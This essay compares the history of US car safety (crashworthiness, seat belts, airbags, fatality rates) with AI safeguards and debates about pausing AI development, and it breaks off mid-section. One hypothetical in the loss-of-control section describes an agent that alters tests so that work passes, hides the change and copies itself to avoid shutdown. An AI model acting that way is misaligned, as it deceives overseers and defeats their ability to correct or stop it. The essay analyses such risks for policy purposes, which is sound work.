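# Does the history of car safety show that AI can be made safe without halting its development?

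## Crash safety and AI safety: the background

Crash safety engineering is the design of vehicles, roads and rules so that fewer crashes happen and fewer people get hurt in those that do. AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or through its own behaviour. People who want safeguards for AI without an end to its development often point to the history of cars, which became much safer while manufacturers went on building and selling them.

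### Preventing a crash and surviving one

Until the middle of the twentieth century, most work on road safety tried to prevent crashes by changing how people drove. Campaigners told people to slow down and stay sober, and the police enforced traffic laws. But some crashes happen anyway, and some cars protect their occupants better than others.

In the U.S. Code's *§ 32301. Definitions*, "crash avoidance" means preventing or mitigating a crash, and "crashworthiness" means the protection a car gives its passengers against injury or death in an accident. Good brakes help with crash avoidance, while a roof that holds when the car rolls over improves crashworthiness.

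The study of crashworthiness owes much to Hugh De Haven, a First World War pilot who survived a serious crash and wondered why other men died in milder ones. In 1942 he published an analysis of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. Their survival depended on what they landed on and how abruptly it stopped them, as well as on their speed. William Haddon, a physician who in 1966 became head of the new US National Traffic Safety Agency, built on this work. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon concluded that a substantial majority of the people who died in car crashes would have lived if their vehicles had packaged them properly. He inferred this from what a human body can withstand; crash statistics are needed to estimate how many lives better design actually saved.

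Simple mechanics shows why packaging matters. A body that moves at speed *v* and comes evenly to rest over a distance *d* decelerates at *v*²/(2*d*), so ten times the distance means a tenth of the force. If a driver is travelling at 50 km/h and their head stops within 5 centimetres against a hard dashboard, the deceleration is about 200 times that of gravity. If a belt holds the driver to the seat while the front of the car crumples by half a metre, the deceleration is about 20 times that of gravity.

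The lawyer Ralph Nader, later the best-known American campaigner for safer cars, made the idea easy to picture in *The American Automobile Designed for Death?* (1958), where he described most accidents as two collisions. In the first, the car hits something. In the second, the occupant, still moving, hits the steering wheel, the dashboard or the mirror, or flies out through a door that the impact has opened. Nader argued that the second collision causes the deaths and injuries, and that there is "nothing accidental about this", since manufacturers choose what the occupant will hit.

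This account applies to people inside the car but leaves out pedestrians, who are injured by the vehicle's exterior. In his opening talk at an April 1966 symposium, published in the National Academy of Engineering's *Traffic Safety* (1967), Haddon said that each day vehicle interiors injured some 7,000 Americans and about a thousand pedestrians were hurt.

### Before, during and after the crash

In the same talk, Haddon divided the problem into three phases, which he called initiation, crash and cleanup. His late-1960s paper *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (republished 2021) uses the names that lasted.

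The pre-crash phase covers everything that makes a crash more or less likely, such as alcohol, blowouts and poor road signs. Regular vehicle inspection is part of this phase because it can catch worn brakes before they fail. Haddon cited evidence that death rates fall where inspection is introduced, though this association does not rule out other causes.

The crash phase lasts a fraction of a second, and the design of the vehicle and the roadside largely determines what happens to people during it. Haddon's plainest example is the steering column. For about seventy years, manufacturers had fitted a rigid shaft that pointed at the driver's chest. In the autumn of 1966, three of the four big American companies introduced columns that absorb the energy of the impact, and a university group's preliminary work estimated that these reduced driver injuries and deaths by 70 to 80 per cent. Canis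 (2021) recounts in *Motor Vehicle Safety* that the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 directed the federal government to set safety standards for motor vehicles. Energy-absorbing columns were among the first features that US regulators required in all new cars under the Act.

In the post-crash phase, the injured person is alive but may still die. Trained ambulance crews are the obvious measure, but they were neglected. Haddon quoted a survey of 133 American cities and towns in which 38 per cent had no agency in control of ambulance services.

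This division makes it easier to see that the cause of a crash and the best place to reduce its harm can lie in different phases. If a drunk driver causes a crash, a stronger door latch may still save the passenger. People used to infer, mistakenly, that safety measures should concentrate on drivers because drivers cause many crashes. Haddon thought preventing all crashes was clearly unattainable, and he estimated that at least one car in five would injure someone inside it at some point before it was scrapped. A manufacturer could therefore hardly treat a crash as outside the normal use of a car.

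### How developers make and release a frontier model

Here, a safeguard is any measure, such as a seat belt, that lowers the risk from a product while the product stays in use. Knowing how AI is built helps to identify the equivalent safeguards for AI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write an essay, repair a computer program and interpret a photograph, whereas older systems did one job each. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of making a frontier model. Over 100 experts produced the survey, with advisers from more than 30 countries.

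The first big stage is pre-training. Developers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. A training program shows the network an example, measures its error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and researchers still poorly understand how the finished network works.

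Developers then make this raw model useful through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers test the model between rounds and continue until the results satisfy them.

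Some of these tests are evaluations relevant to safety, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves, usually before release. Some evaluations resemble exams in programming or science, while others check for dangerous abilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out this ability from their tests and released the models with additional safeguards. As in this case, an evaluation usually informs a decision that the company itself makes. A worrying result can lead the company to add safeguards or delay the release.

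Before release, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window or a web browser. If that software lets the model plan and act over many steps with little human oversight, the combined system is called an AI agent. Most companies keep the weights on computers they control and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter the model. In either case, the developer can keep collecting reports of problems and issue improved versions.

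As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues report that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Their survey, which uses evidence from before December 2025, put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

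### The kinds of safeguard

Developers can change the model itself, control what goes into and out of it, or limit who can use it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a guide to AI rules in different countries, lists the examples of such measures in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and most of them fall into a few types.

During post-training, developers train the model to refuse or reply unhelpfully to certain requests, such as those for instructions to make a nerve agent. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the model's weights, along with everything else it has learned. Developers may also remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand, so that the model has less to reveal.

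A filter works without changing the model. It is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks any it classifies as harmful.

According to an update on technical safeguards to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers can monitor hardware, users' requests, the computations inside the model and its outputs. Monitoring an account over time may reveal that twenty harmless-looking questions are part of one dangerous project, which a filter that checks one question at a time would miss. The developer can then close the account.

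Developers can limit who has access to a model. A company may release a new model only to vetted users and admit more as it gains experience, or it may decline to publish the weights. Publishing the weights weakens the other safeguards. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so they do not cover copies that other people run. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove it.

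Each type of safeguard has gaps, so developers use several together, a strategy they call defence-in-depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. If refusal training and a filter each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But the second layer adds no protection against a trick that defeats both.

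Some protection lies outside the model. Bengio and colleagues include measures to strengthen critical infrastructure and help institutions respond to new threats, because they assume that safeguards will sometimes fail. Ambulances play the same role in crash safety, since they affect the outcome of a crash although they aren't part of the car.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. A criminal who gets a model to write code for breaking into a company's network is misusing it, though the model may be working exactly as the criminal wants. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers with links to governments already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

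In loss of control, the harm comes from an AI system that acts against what its developers and users want, in a way they cannot readily stop. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent alters the tests instead, hides the change, and copies itself to another computer when an engineer tries to shut it down. Nobody involved meant any harm. Bengio and colleagues use the term somewhat more narrowly, for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

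An ordinary malfunction is neither of these. If a model invents a legal precedent, someone may be harmed, but the user can discard the answer and the developer can work on the fault.

The distinction affects which safeguards can help. Filtering out dangerous requests and vetting customers do little when the request is harmless and the danger comes from how the agent carries it out. Monitoring what the system does can help against both this danger and deliberate misuse, if the monitoring works. The two can also combine, as when someone deliberately sets an agent to spread across other people's computers and then cannot stop it.

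### From safeguards to a halt

"Without halting its development" covers several policies that differ in what happens to work on more capable models and in what would bring that work back to full speed.

| Policy | Work on more capable models | Return to full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only | Continues at the speed developers choose | Does not arise |
| Slowdown | Continues at a deliberately lower speed | When those who imposed the limit lift it |
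| Pause | Stops | On a set date, or once a set condition holds |
| Halt | Stops across the industry | No date |

All of these concern development. Even a halt would leave existing models in use, unless someone also withdrew them.

The lines between safeguards, slowdowns, pauses and halts are less clear than they look in a table. A compulsory three-month test before release is a safeguard even though it causes delay, and it counts as a slowdown only if it is also meant to slow development. A pause until researchers can prove a model safe could become a halt if they never find a proof. A company that postpones one model has not paused the industry, even if it sets an example.

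These positions are easy to confuse. Someone who points out that society made cars safer without banning them has given a reason against a halt, but may still accept a slowdown, which some people in the industry argued for in 2026, or a two-year pause. Two people can therefore cite the same history of seat belts and steering columns and want different AI policies. The question is whether the way cars became safer, while people kept building and driving them, gives good reason to expect that developers and governments can make AI safe without a halt.

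## What the comparison with cars is used to argue

### Rules of the road instead of a ban

In July 2023 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, compared AI with the car in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He wrote that the first car crash came soon after the first cars, but "we didn't ban cars". Instead, people adopted speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and laws against drunk driving. He thought AI was where cars were before speed limits and seat belts. He concluded that the best reason to believe people can manage the risks of AI is that "we have done it before".

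Most of the essay concerns problems already visible in 2023, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs and pupils who let AI write their homework. Gates looked for precedents, such as email users learning to spot scams and schools adapting to the pocket calculator. But he explicitly set aside AI that could learn any subject or task and might form its own goals, which he thought could be a decade or a century away. His argument from cars therefore didn't cover loss of control, and applying it to that risk requires further reasoning.

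Gates also opposed a temporary stop. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Gates rejected such ideas on grounds unrelated to cars, writing that criminals would go on making new tools, so the people defending against them had to keep up. Fortune (2023) had reported a blunter version of his argument in May, that stopping "the good guys" from building strong AI guarantees that they won't be the ones who have it.

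A reader can accept either of these arguments without the other. The history of cars is meant to show that rules can work, and the point about criminals that a halt would backfire. The second argument assumes that a halt would bind only careful developers. An industry-wide halt would bind careless ones too, if anyone could enforce it.

### The years before the rules

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and helped to found OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the same history. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that regulation of AI had to be "proactive", because by the time governments reacted it would be too late. According to Fortune (2017), he said AI threatened the existence of civilisation in a way that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had not. In a longer quotation published by Roca News, apparently from the same remarks, Musk said that normally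 many bad things happen, the public protests, and years later a government sets up a regulatory agency, while companies resist.

Elon Musk compared AI with seat belts in a September 2018 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. Indie Auto's *Elon Musk’s infamous interview* (2018) quotes the passage at length. Musk argued that the figures on seat belts were "extremely obvious", yet the industry successfully fought regulation for years, and many people died before regulators insisted on seat belts. He said society could not take ten years to regulate AI once it became dangerous. In Alphr's *Elon Musk warns AI is “outside of human control”*, an account of the same interview, he lists the stages that cause the delay: damage or deaths, an outcry, an investigation, a committee, rule-making and only then enforceable regulation.

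Musk therefore wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, like the ones that oversee aviation and medicines. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* recounts another conversation with Rogan in which he asked for one. He conceded that companies might come to control such an agency, but he thought an industry body would be even easier for them to control.

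Gates looked at how car safety turned out, while Musk looked at how long it took and who died in the meantime. Their policies were closer than this suggests. Although Musk later signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, in these interviews he asked for earlier rules, which developers could follow while continuing their work.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote the study of technological progress, is enthusiastic about new technology but also wants safety work to start earlier. In *Towards a Philosophy of Safety* (2022), he treats safety as a part of progress that people must deliberately engineer. Past generations often learned about a hazard after it had hurt people, and Crawford argues that as technologies grow more powerful, people should identify more hazards in advance. In *A Plea for Solutionism on AI Safety* (2023), he applies this attitude to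 AI, rejecting both the view that there is no danger and the view that nobody can deal with it. His position shows that someone can support continued development without wanting to leave safety problems to be fixed afterwards.

### Seat belts and innovation

The fullest official use of the comparison is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should approach AI. The resulting report takes no side on any particular bill. The heading of its short case study of seat belts calls the choice between safety and innovation a false binary.

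Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate by the US road safety agency that seat belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year across four decades. They argue that belts do not interfere with a car's purpose of carrying people from place to place, and that belt laws have not made American manufacturers less competitive or cars unaffordable. They also point out that public opinion can change. A 1984 Washington Post poll found 65 per cent of Americans against compulsory belt use, which almost everyone now takes for granted.

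The estimate of lives saved has a named source, but the remarks about competitiveness and price come without figures. Even if those remarks are right, the seat belt is an easy case, because it is a cheap part that manufacturers can install without changing the engine. Some AI safeguards are similar. For example, a program that watches for suspicious accounts does not change the model. Other safeguards affect the abilities customers pay for. A model that can find flaws in a company's software so that the company can repair them can also help criminals exploit them. Gates wrote in *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of an essay from August 2026, that nobody has managed to separate the harmful use of this ability from the harmless one. Removing the ability would make the model safer but less useful to the people defending the software.

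Bommasani and colleagues name several weaknesses in their own comparison. AI changes many times faster than cars did, so society has much less time to settle on rules. A government can regulate the cars on its own roads, but computing technologies cross borders. Drivers can considerably reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of the effects of widely used AI on society.

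The point about opting out is weaker than the other two, since cars also endanger pedestrians, who never chose to use them. The risks differ in scale, though, because a car endangers people on a particular street, while a dangerous pathogen could reach everyone.

Besides seat belts, they briefly cite pesticides and building codes as examples of regulation that worked, but they give more space to tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet, and the large legal settlement between the states and the companies came in 1998. The manufacturers had confirmed the harm in their own research and spent those years casting doubt on it. "We have done it before" is in a way true of tobacco, but few people would want to repeat that process. Anyone who uses cars as the precedent for AI should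 therefore explain why AI is more like cars than like cigarettes.

### What Gates withdrew in 2026 and what he kept

On 26 August 2026, Gates (2026) wrote about the subject again, much more pessimistically, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. One sentence in the reprint looks like a retraction. Gates wrote that analogies to the effects of past innovations are "misleading" because people have no experience of a technology that spreads quickly or that can "think and move like a human". Whether this withdraws the comparison with cars depends on which effects he meant.

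The passages that develop the point are about jobs. Americans' move from farms to offices took several generations and created work that needed human thinking, which AI can do. Gates's most emphatic statement, that the AI era is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different", comes from an interview with the New York Times. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carried the statement, he is disputing the promise that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. Even if he is entirely right about jobs, it doesn't follow that safeguards for AI will fail.

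Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics and governance of AI, disputed the essay's claim of novelty the next day. In *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"*, Bryson (2026) pointed to an economist at the European Central Bank who is examining whether generative AI is really a break from the internet, or the internet from the telegraph. Bryson wrote that there is no evidence so far that it is. This is a fair challenge to the passages on jobs, but it has less bearing on safety, because a technology could affect the economy just as the internet did and still help somebody make a weapon.

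Gates's essay makes a different argument about safety. He wrote that criminals with little skill will be able to do more damage, and that attackers are gaining new powers faster than defenders can repair the weaknesses. He also wrote that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*, he warned that more powerful models could begin to act against people's interests and that "we could lose control". He had left this risk out in 2023. He told the technology news site GeekWire that he used to think of it as a problem for "many years from now" but was no longer convinced of that.

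Yet Gates still drew his remedies from history, proposing an international organisation modelled on nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In the same interview he called for compulsory monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, since that ability could help someone to engineer a disease. The monitoring would cover free models too, and the rules would have to prevent a company from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. Gates scorned the arrangement that the US government had just adopted, under which it asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. He asked what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it.

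Gates had also changed his mind about speed. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he wrote that he "would likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but that he did not expect one. This is not quite a reversal, because a slowdown is milder than the temporary stop he opposed in 2023. His reason for not making a slowdown his plan matters because someone who works on safeguards only because nobody could bring about a halt has no grounds for feeling reassured, unlike someone who believes safeguards will be enough.

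Instead of a slowdown, Bryson proposed charging companies "a fortune" if they fail to make their products governable, maintainable and safe to use. The law treats makers of defective cars similarly.

In early December 2026, Gates attacked another analogy in *My open letter to Congress about AI*. Some people expect AI to change society as personal computers and the internet did, neither radically nor rapidly, and he called this comparison "totally misleading". The letter still recommends fairly traditional measures. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) lists seven steps, including compulsory safety testing of powerful models, government oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Gates therefore draws on past policy measures even though he rejects the past as a guide to how fast and how deeply AI will change society.

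His change of mind is not itself evidence against the comparison with cars. He is well informed and has a long record in the industry, but he is one person and could have been wrong either time. His reasons deserve more weight than his change of mind, and they can be tested by checking whether attackers are outpacing defenders and whether companies are willing to slow down first.

### Four claims about cars

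"We made cars safe without banning them" runs together several claims that support different policies.

| Claim about cars | Who relies on it | What it would support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Society did not need a ban | Gates in 2023 | Rejecting a halt |
| Safeguards did not spoil the product | Bommasani and colleagues | Requiring safeguards without fear for the industry |
| Engineers could add safeguards after release | Gates in 2023 | Releasing models now and correcting them later |
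| Governments had to compel the makers | Musk | Binding rules in place of promises |

Society did not ban cars, but the claim that it did not need to is a judgement that depends on whether the benefits of driving were worth the deaths that occurred before the safeguards arrived. The comparison is also inexact, because a ban on cars would have taken existing cars off the road, whereas a halt to AI development would stop only the making of more capable models. The nearest equivalent for cars would have been a decision in, say, 1930 to allow no engine more powerful than those already on sale. Gates's remark about banning cars does not show whether that would have been a mistake.

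The claim that engineers could add safeguards later holds better for some AI models than for cars. When a manufacturer introduced a better steering column, people who owned older cars kept the rigid one until they bought another car. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer overnight. But a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so the claim holds less well for those models than for cars.

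If governments had to force carmakers to make cars safer, cars are an awkward example for people defending voluntary safeguards. Someone can also believe, as Musk did, both that makers need to be forced and that forcing them after release comes too late.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument against a halt looks like this:

1. Cars were very dangerous when people first drove them in large numbers, and they became much safer while manufacturers went on building and selling them.
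2. This happened largely because engineers and officials learned from crashes, designed safeguards that worked, and got them into cars, by law where the makers resisted.
3. The features of cars and their makers that allowed this process to succeed are present in AI and its developers too.
4. Therefore the same process can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level while development continues.
5. If it can, there is no need for a halt.

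The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which people who make the comparison tend to leave unstated. In 2023 Gates compared the early days of AI to the early days of driving, but he did not identify the features that made driving safer or look for them in AI. Bommasani and colleagues went further and listed differences between cars and AI, but they did not work out which ones would stop the process from working.

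Society's standard of acceptable risk for cars does not automatically apply to AI either. People put up with many road deaths in return for being able to travel, and each death was a separate event. Someone who accepts that trade might still refuse a one per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity, even if the average person's risk were the same in both cases.

### When an analogy supports an inference

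The philosopher of science Mary Hesse analysed this kind of reasoning in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She distinguished the likeness between the things compared from the causal relations among the features within each thing. An echo is like the reflection of light, for instance, and the pitch of a sound is like a colour. An example of a causal relation is the way a vibrating body produces a sound of a certain pitch. For Hesse, an analogy supports a prediction only if, in the known case, the shared features are causally connected with the predicted feature, and no known difference between the cases affects something essential to that connection.

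The comparison between light and sound also shows that an analogy can work for one purpose and fail for another. Both behave as waves, and physicists learned a great deal about light by treating it like sound. But because sound needs a medium such as air, they expected light to need one too, which they called the "ether" and never found. The comparison with cars might likewise hold for only some of the risks of AI.

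Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), turned this approach into a test with two parts. The person making the argument must first state how the features and the result are connected in the known case. There must then be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and that no critical difference would prevent it. To infer from cars that the danger of AI can be greatly reduced without a ban, one must explain how certain features of cars led to such a reduction in the danger of driving, and then give evidence that AI has those features or something that does the same job. Passing the test shows that a conclusion is plausible, but not that it is true.

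This test rules out some bad arguments on both sides. Cars and AI models are both profitable, popular and made by a fairly small number of large companies, but these similarities strengthen the inference only if they helped to make cars safer. A difference counts as a disanalogy only if it would interrupt the process by which cars became safer, so it is not enough to point out that a car is a machine on wheels and a model is a set of numbers.

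### Six conditions to check

Applying Bartha's test means identifying the conditions that the process in the second premise needed in order to work. The first condition below is about the history of cars, and the others are about features that AI would have to share.

1. **The car record is as claimed.** Driving must have become much safer, safeguards must account for a good part of the improvement, and it must have happened without anything resembling a halt. If deaths fell mainly for other reasons, there is much less for AI developers to copy.

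2. **People see failures and learn from them.** A car crash leaves wreckage and witnesses, and thousands of similar crashes let an engineer find the pattern. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to be able to learn from AI's failures in a comparable way. The condition would fail if serious failures went unnoticed, or if the first clear one was already a catastrophe.

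3. **Tests and safeguards hold.** The concrete wall in a crash test does not study the car and look for its weak side. A person who wants a model's help with a weapon will try one wording after another until something gets past the filter. A safeguard for AI has to survive that kind of effort, and the model has to behave in use as it did in the test.

4. **Harm can be undone.** No one can undo a death, in a car or anywhere else. The condition is that society as a whole can recover from a failure and still correct the product afterwards. Even the worst car crash left everyone else free to redesign the car. This is what Musk had in mind in 2017 when he set AI apart from car accidents and bad food.

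5. **Fixes arrive in time.** What counts is the delay compared with the growth of the hazard. Take Musk's ten years. If a hazard doubles every ten years, it is twice as large when the rule arrives. If it doubles every year, it is about a thousand times as large.

6. **Someone can compel the makers.** Car makers had factories, dealers and a national market that a government could close to them. The caveat about borders in the California report belongs here, and so does Gates's observation to GeekWire that people in the industry would perhaps slow down if everybody else did.

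If each of the six conditions had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them held would be only about 53 per cent. In practice, however, the conditions are not independent, each can be partly met, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If tests before release caught nearly every dangerous fault, developers would have less need to learn from failures in use. A slow fix does less damage when the harm is small and reversible. Whether the conditions hold may also depend on the risk. All six might hold for a chatbot that invents legal precedents, but several might fail for a model that can help design a virus.

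If a condition fails for some risks, the history of cars no longer supports the conclusion that AI can be made safe from those risks without halting its development. That would not establish the case for a halt, which has its own conditions, including a government's ability to compel AI companies. A government that cannot make them adopt a safeguard is unlikely to be able to make them stop development.

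## What made driving safer, and what the record leaves out

The United States is a good place to check the first condition, that the car safety record is as claimed. Its official figures for road deaths go back to 1900, and economists have argued for fifty years about why the death rate fell.

### From the driver to the car

Early on, people tended to blame crashes on the driver, whom a stock joke called "the nut behind the wheel." This suited car makers because it kept the blame off their cars.

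In 1952 John O. Moore founded a crash-injury research centre at Cornell University's aeronautical laboratory, continuing the kind of work De Haven had begun. Moore's staff collected police and medical reports and looked for the part of the car that had caused each person's injuries. They found that people thrown out of a car were several times as likely to die as those who stayed inside, though many people then believed it was safer to be thrown clear. They concluded that stronger door locks, padded dashboards, energy-absorbing steering wheels and seat belts could prevent a large share of injuries. In 1956 the insurer Liberty Mutual paid for a demonstration car based on their work.

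Some American makers began to offer lap belts as an option that same year. A lap belt holds the hips but lets the head and chest swing forward into the dashboard. In 1959 Volvo introduced a better design by its engineer Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejector seats. Bohlin's belt crosses both the hips and the chest, is anchored at three points, and fastens with one hand. Volvo let other makers use the patent without charge.

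American law changed only after a sharp rise in road deaths, from 36,285 in 1961 to 50,894 in 1966. In November 1965 Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style ahead of safety. It opened with the Chevrolet Corvair, which he said was prone to go out of control. General Motors, which made the Corvair, hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in March 1966. President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September, and the first federal standards took effect in January 1968. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel among the features that became compulsory in this period.

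### Why a crumple zone needs a belt

If the front of a car crumples so that a belted driver stops evenly from 50 km/h over 60 centimetres, the driver decelerates at about 16 times gravity (16 g). A head that stops from the same speed within 5 centimetres decelerates at about 200 g. Even at 16 g, holding back a 75-kilogram driver still takes a force equal to the weight of more than a tonne, so nobody can do it by bracing their arms against the wheel.

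Without a belt, the driver keeps moving at the original speed while the car crumples and slows at 16 g. If the driver's chest starts half a metre from the steering wheel, it hits the wheel after about 0.08 seconds, at about 46 km/h. By then the car has almost stopped, so the crumple zone has done almost nothing to protect the driver. A belt ties the driver to the car from the start, so that both stop over the longer distance.

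The cabin must also keep its shape in a crash, or the driver has no room to stop. The American insurers' research institute, IIHS, demonstrated this in 2009 by crashing a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air into a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. The Bel Air's cabin collapsed while the Malibu's held, and the institute concluded that the Bel Air's driver would have died.

### The fight over airbags and the first belt laws

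Most Americans did not wear the seat belts required by law in their cars, so in 1969 federal officials proposed extending Standard 208, the rule on protecting occupants in a crash, to devices that work without any action by the passenger, chiefly airbags. Carmakers objected to the cost and said the technology was not ready. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Richard Nixon at the White House, and the government postponed the rule. As a substitute, many 1974 models had an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress quickly barred regulators from requiring it.

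The Carter administration ordered automatic crash protection in cars in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that officials had not given adequate reasons for cancelling the order. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag.

In July 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, required carmakers to phase in automatic protection unless states with two thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by 1989. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts that same month. Carmakers, hoping to avoid having to install airbags, spent heavily on campaigns for belt laws in other states. Too few states passed adequate laws to cancel the requirement, and in 1991 Congress ordered frontal airbags in all new cars by the 1998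 model year, almost three decades after the first proposal.

Carmakers' doubts about airbags were partly right. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed nearly 300 people, many of them children, in crashes slow enough to survive. Engineers reduced the force and later added systems that keep the airbag from inflating when a small child is in the seat.

The dispute over airbags led to seat belt laws, which have saved more lives than airbags have. Belt use rose from less than 15 per cent in 1983 to over 80 per cent by 2007, according to *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024). *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimates that belts saved 15,485 lives in 2012 and frontal airbags saved 2,930. The number of lives saved each year by all vehicle technologies more than doubled between 1984 and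 1988, mostly because people started using equipment that had been in their cars for years.

### A lower rate and a larger toll

The usual measure of road safety is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which accounts for the growth of driving. The figures below for 1921 and 1966 come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Those for 2025 come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*.

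| Year | Deaths | Vehicle miles (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | about 3,300 | 1.10 |

Driving became much safer. At the 1966 death rate per mile, Americans would have suffered about 183,000 traffic deaths in 2025, five times the actual number.

The same figures count against crediting the 1966 Act with the whole improvement. The rate fell by 77 per cent between 1921 and 1966, before any federal standard applied, and by 80 per cent from 1966 to 2025, or about 3.2 per cent a year before the Act and 2.7 per cent a year after it. Makers had been improving cars without compulsion for much of the period before the Act. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024) lists headlights, automatic windscreen wipers, shatterproof glass and better brakes among the industry's own advances since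 the Model T.

Much of the early gain came from things like traffic lights, driving licences and paved roads, which a country can introduce only once. By the early 1960s the improvement had stopped, and the death rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. Further progress had to come from something new, and we can't tell from the trend alone how much of it came from vehicle design.

The table also shows that deaths can rise while the risk per mile falls. Between 1921 and 1966 the risk per mile fell by more than three quarters, but people drove seventeen times as far, so annual deaths nearly quadrupled. In 1966 the risk per mile was close to its lowest level up to then, yet more people died than in any earlier year. Annual deaths peaked at 55,600 in 1972. In the same way, if developers halve the rate at which an AI system causes harm while its use grows fourfold, the total harm doubles.

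Nobody halted the car industry for the sake of safety. The closest thing to a halt came in the Second World War, when the US government stopped the production of civilian cars and rationed petrol. Road deaths fell by 40 per cent from 1941 to 1943, mostly because people drove less, while deaths per mile fell by only about 4 per cent. In 1974, after an oil crisis and a new national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, deaths per mile fell by 14 per cent in one year, the steepest drop since 1938. The speed limit cannot explain the whole drop, because the crisis also changed who drove and when.

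Progress has since been uneven. The rate was 1.10 in 2011, rose to 1.38 in 2021, and was back to 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimated rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, the second-lowest for any half-year.

### How officials count the lives saved

Simons and colleagues estimate that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 860,000 lives in the United States from 1968 to 2019, including 40,099 in 2019. These figures come from a model because prevented deaths can't be observed. Kahane explains the method with an example.

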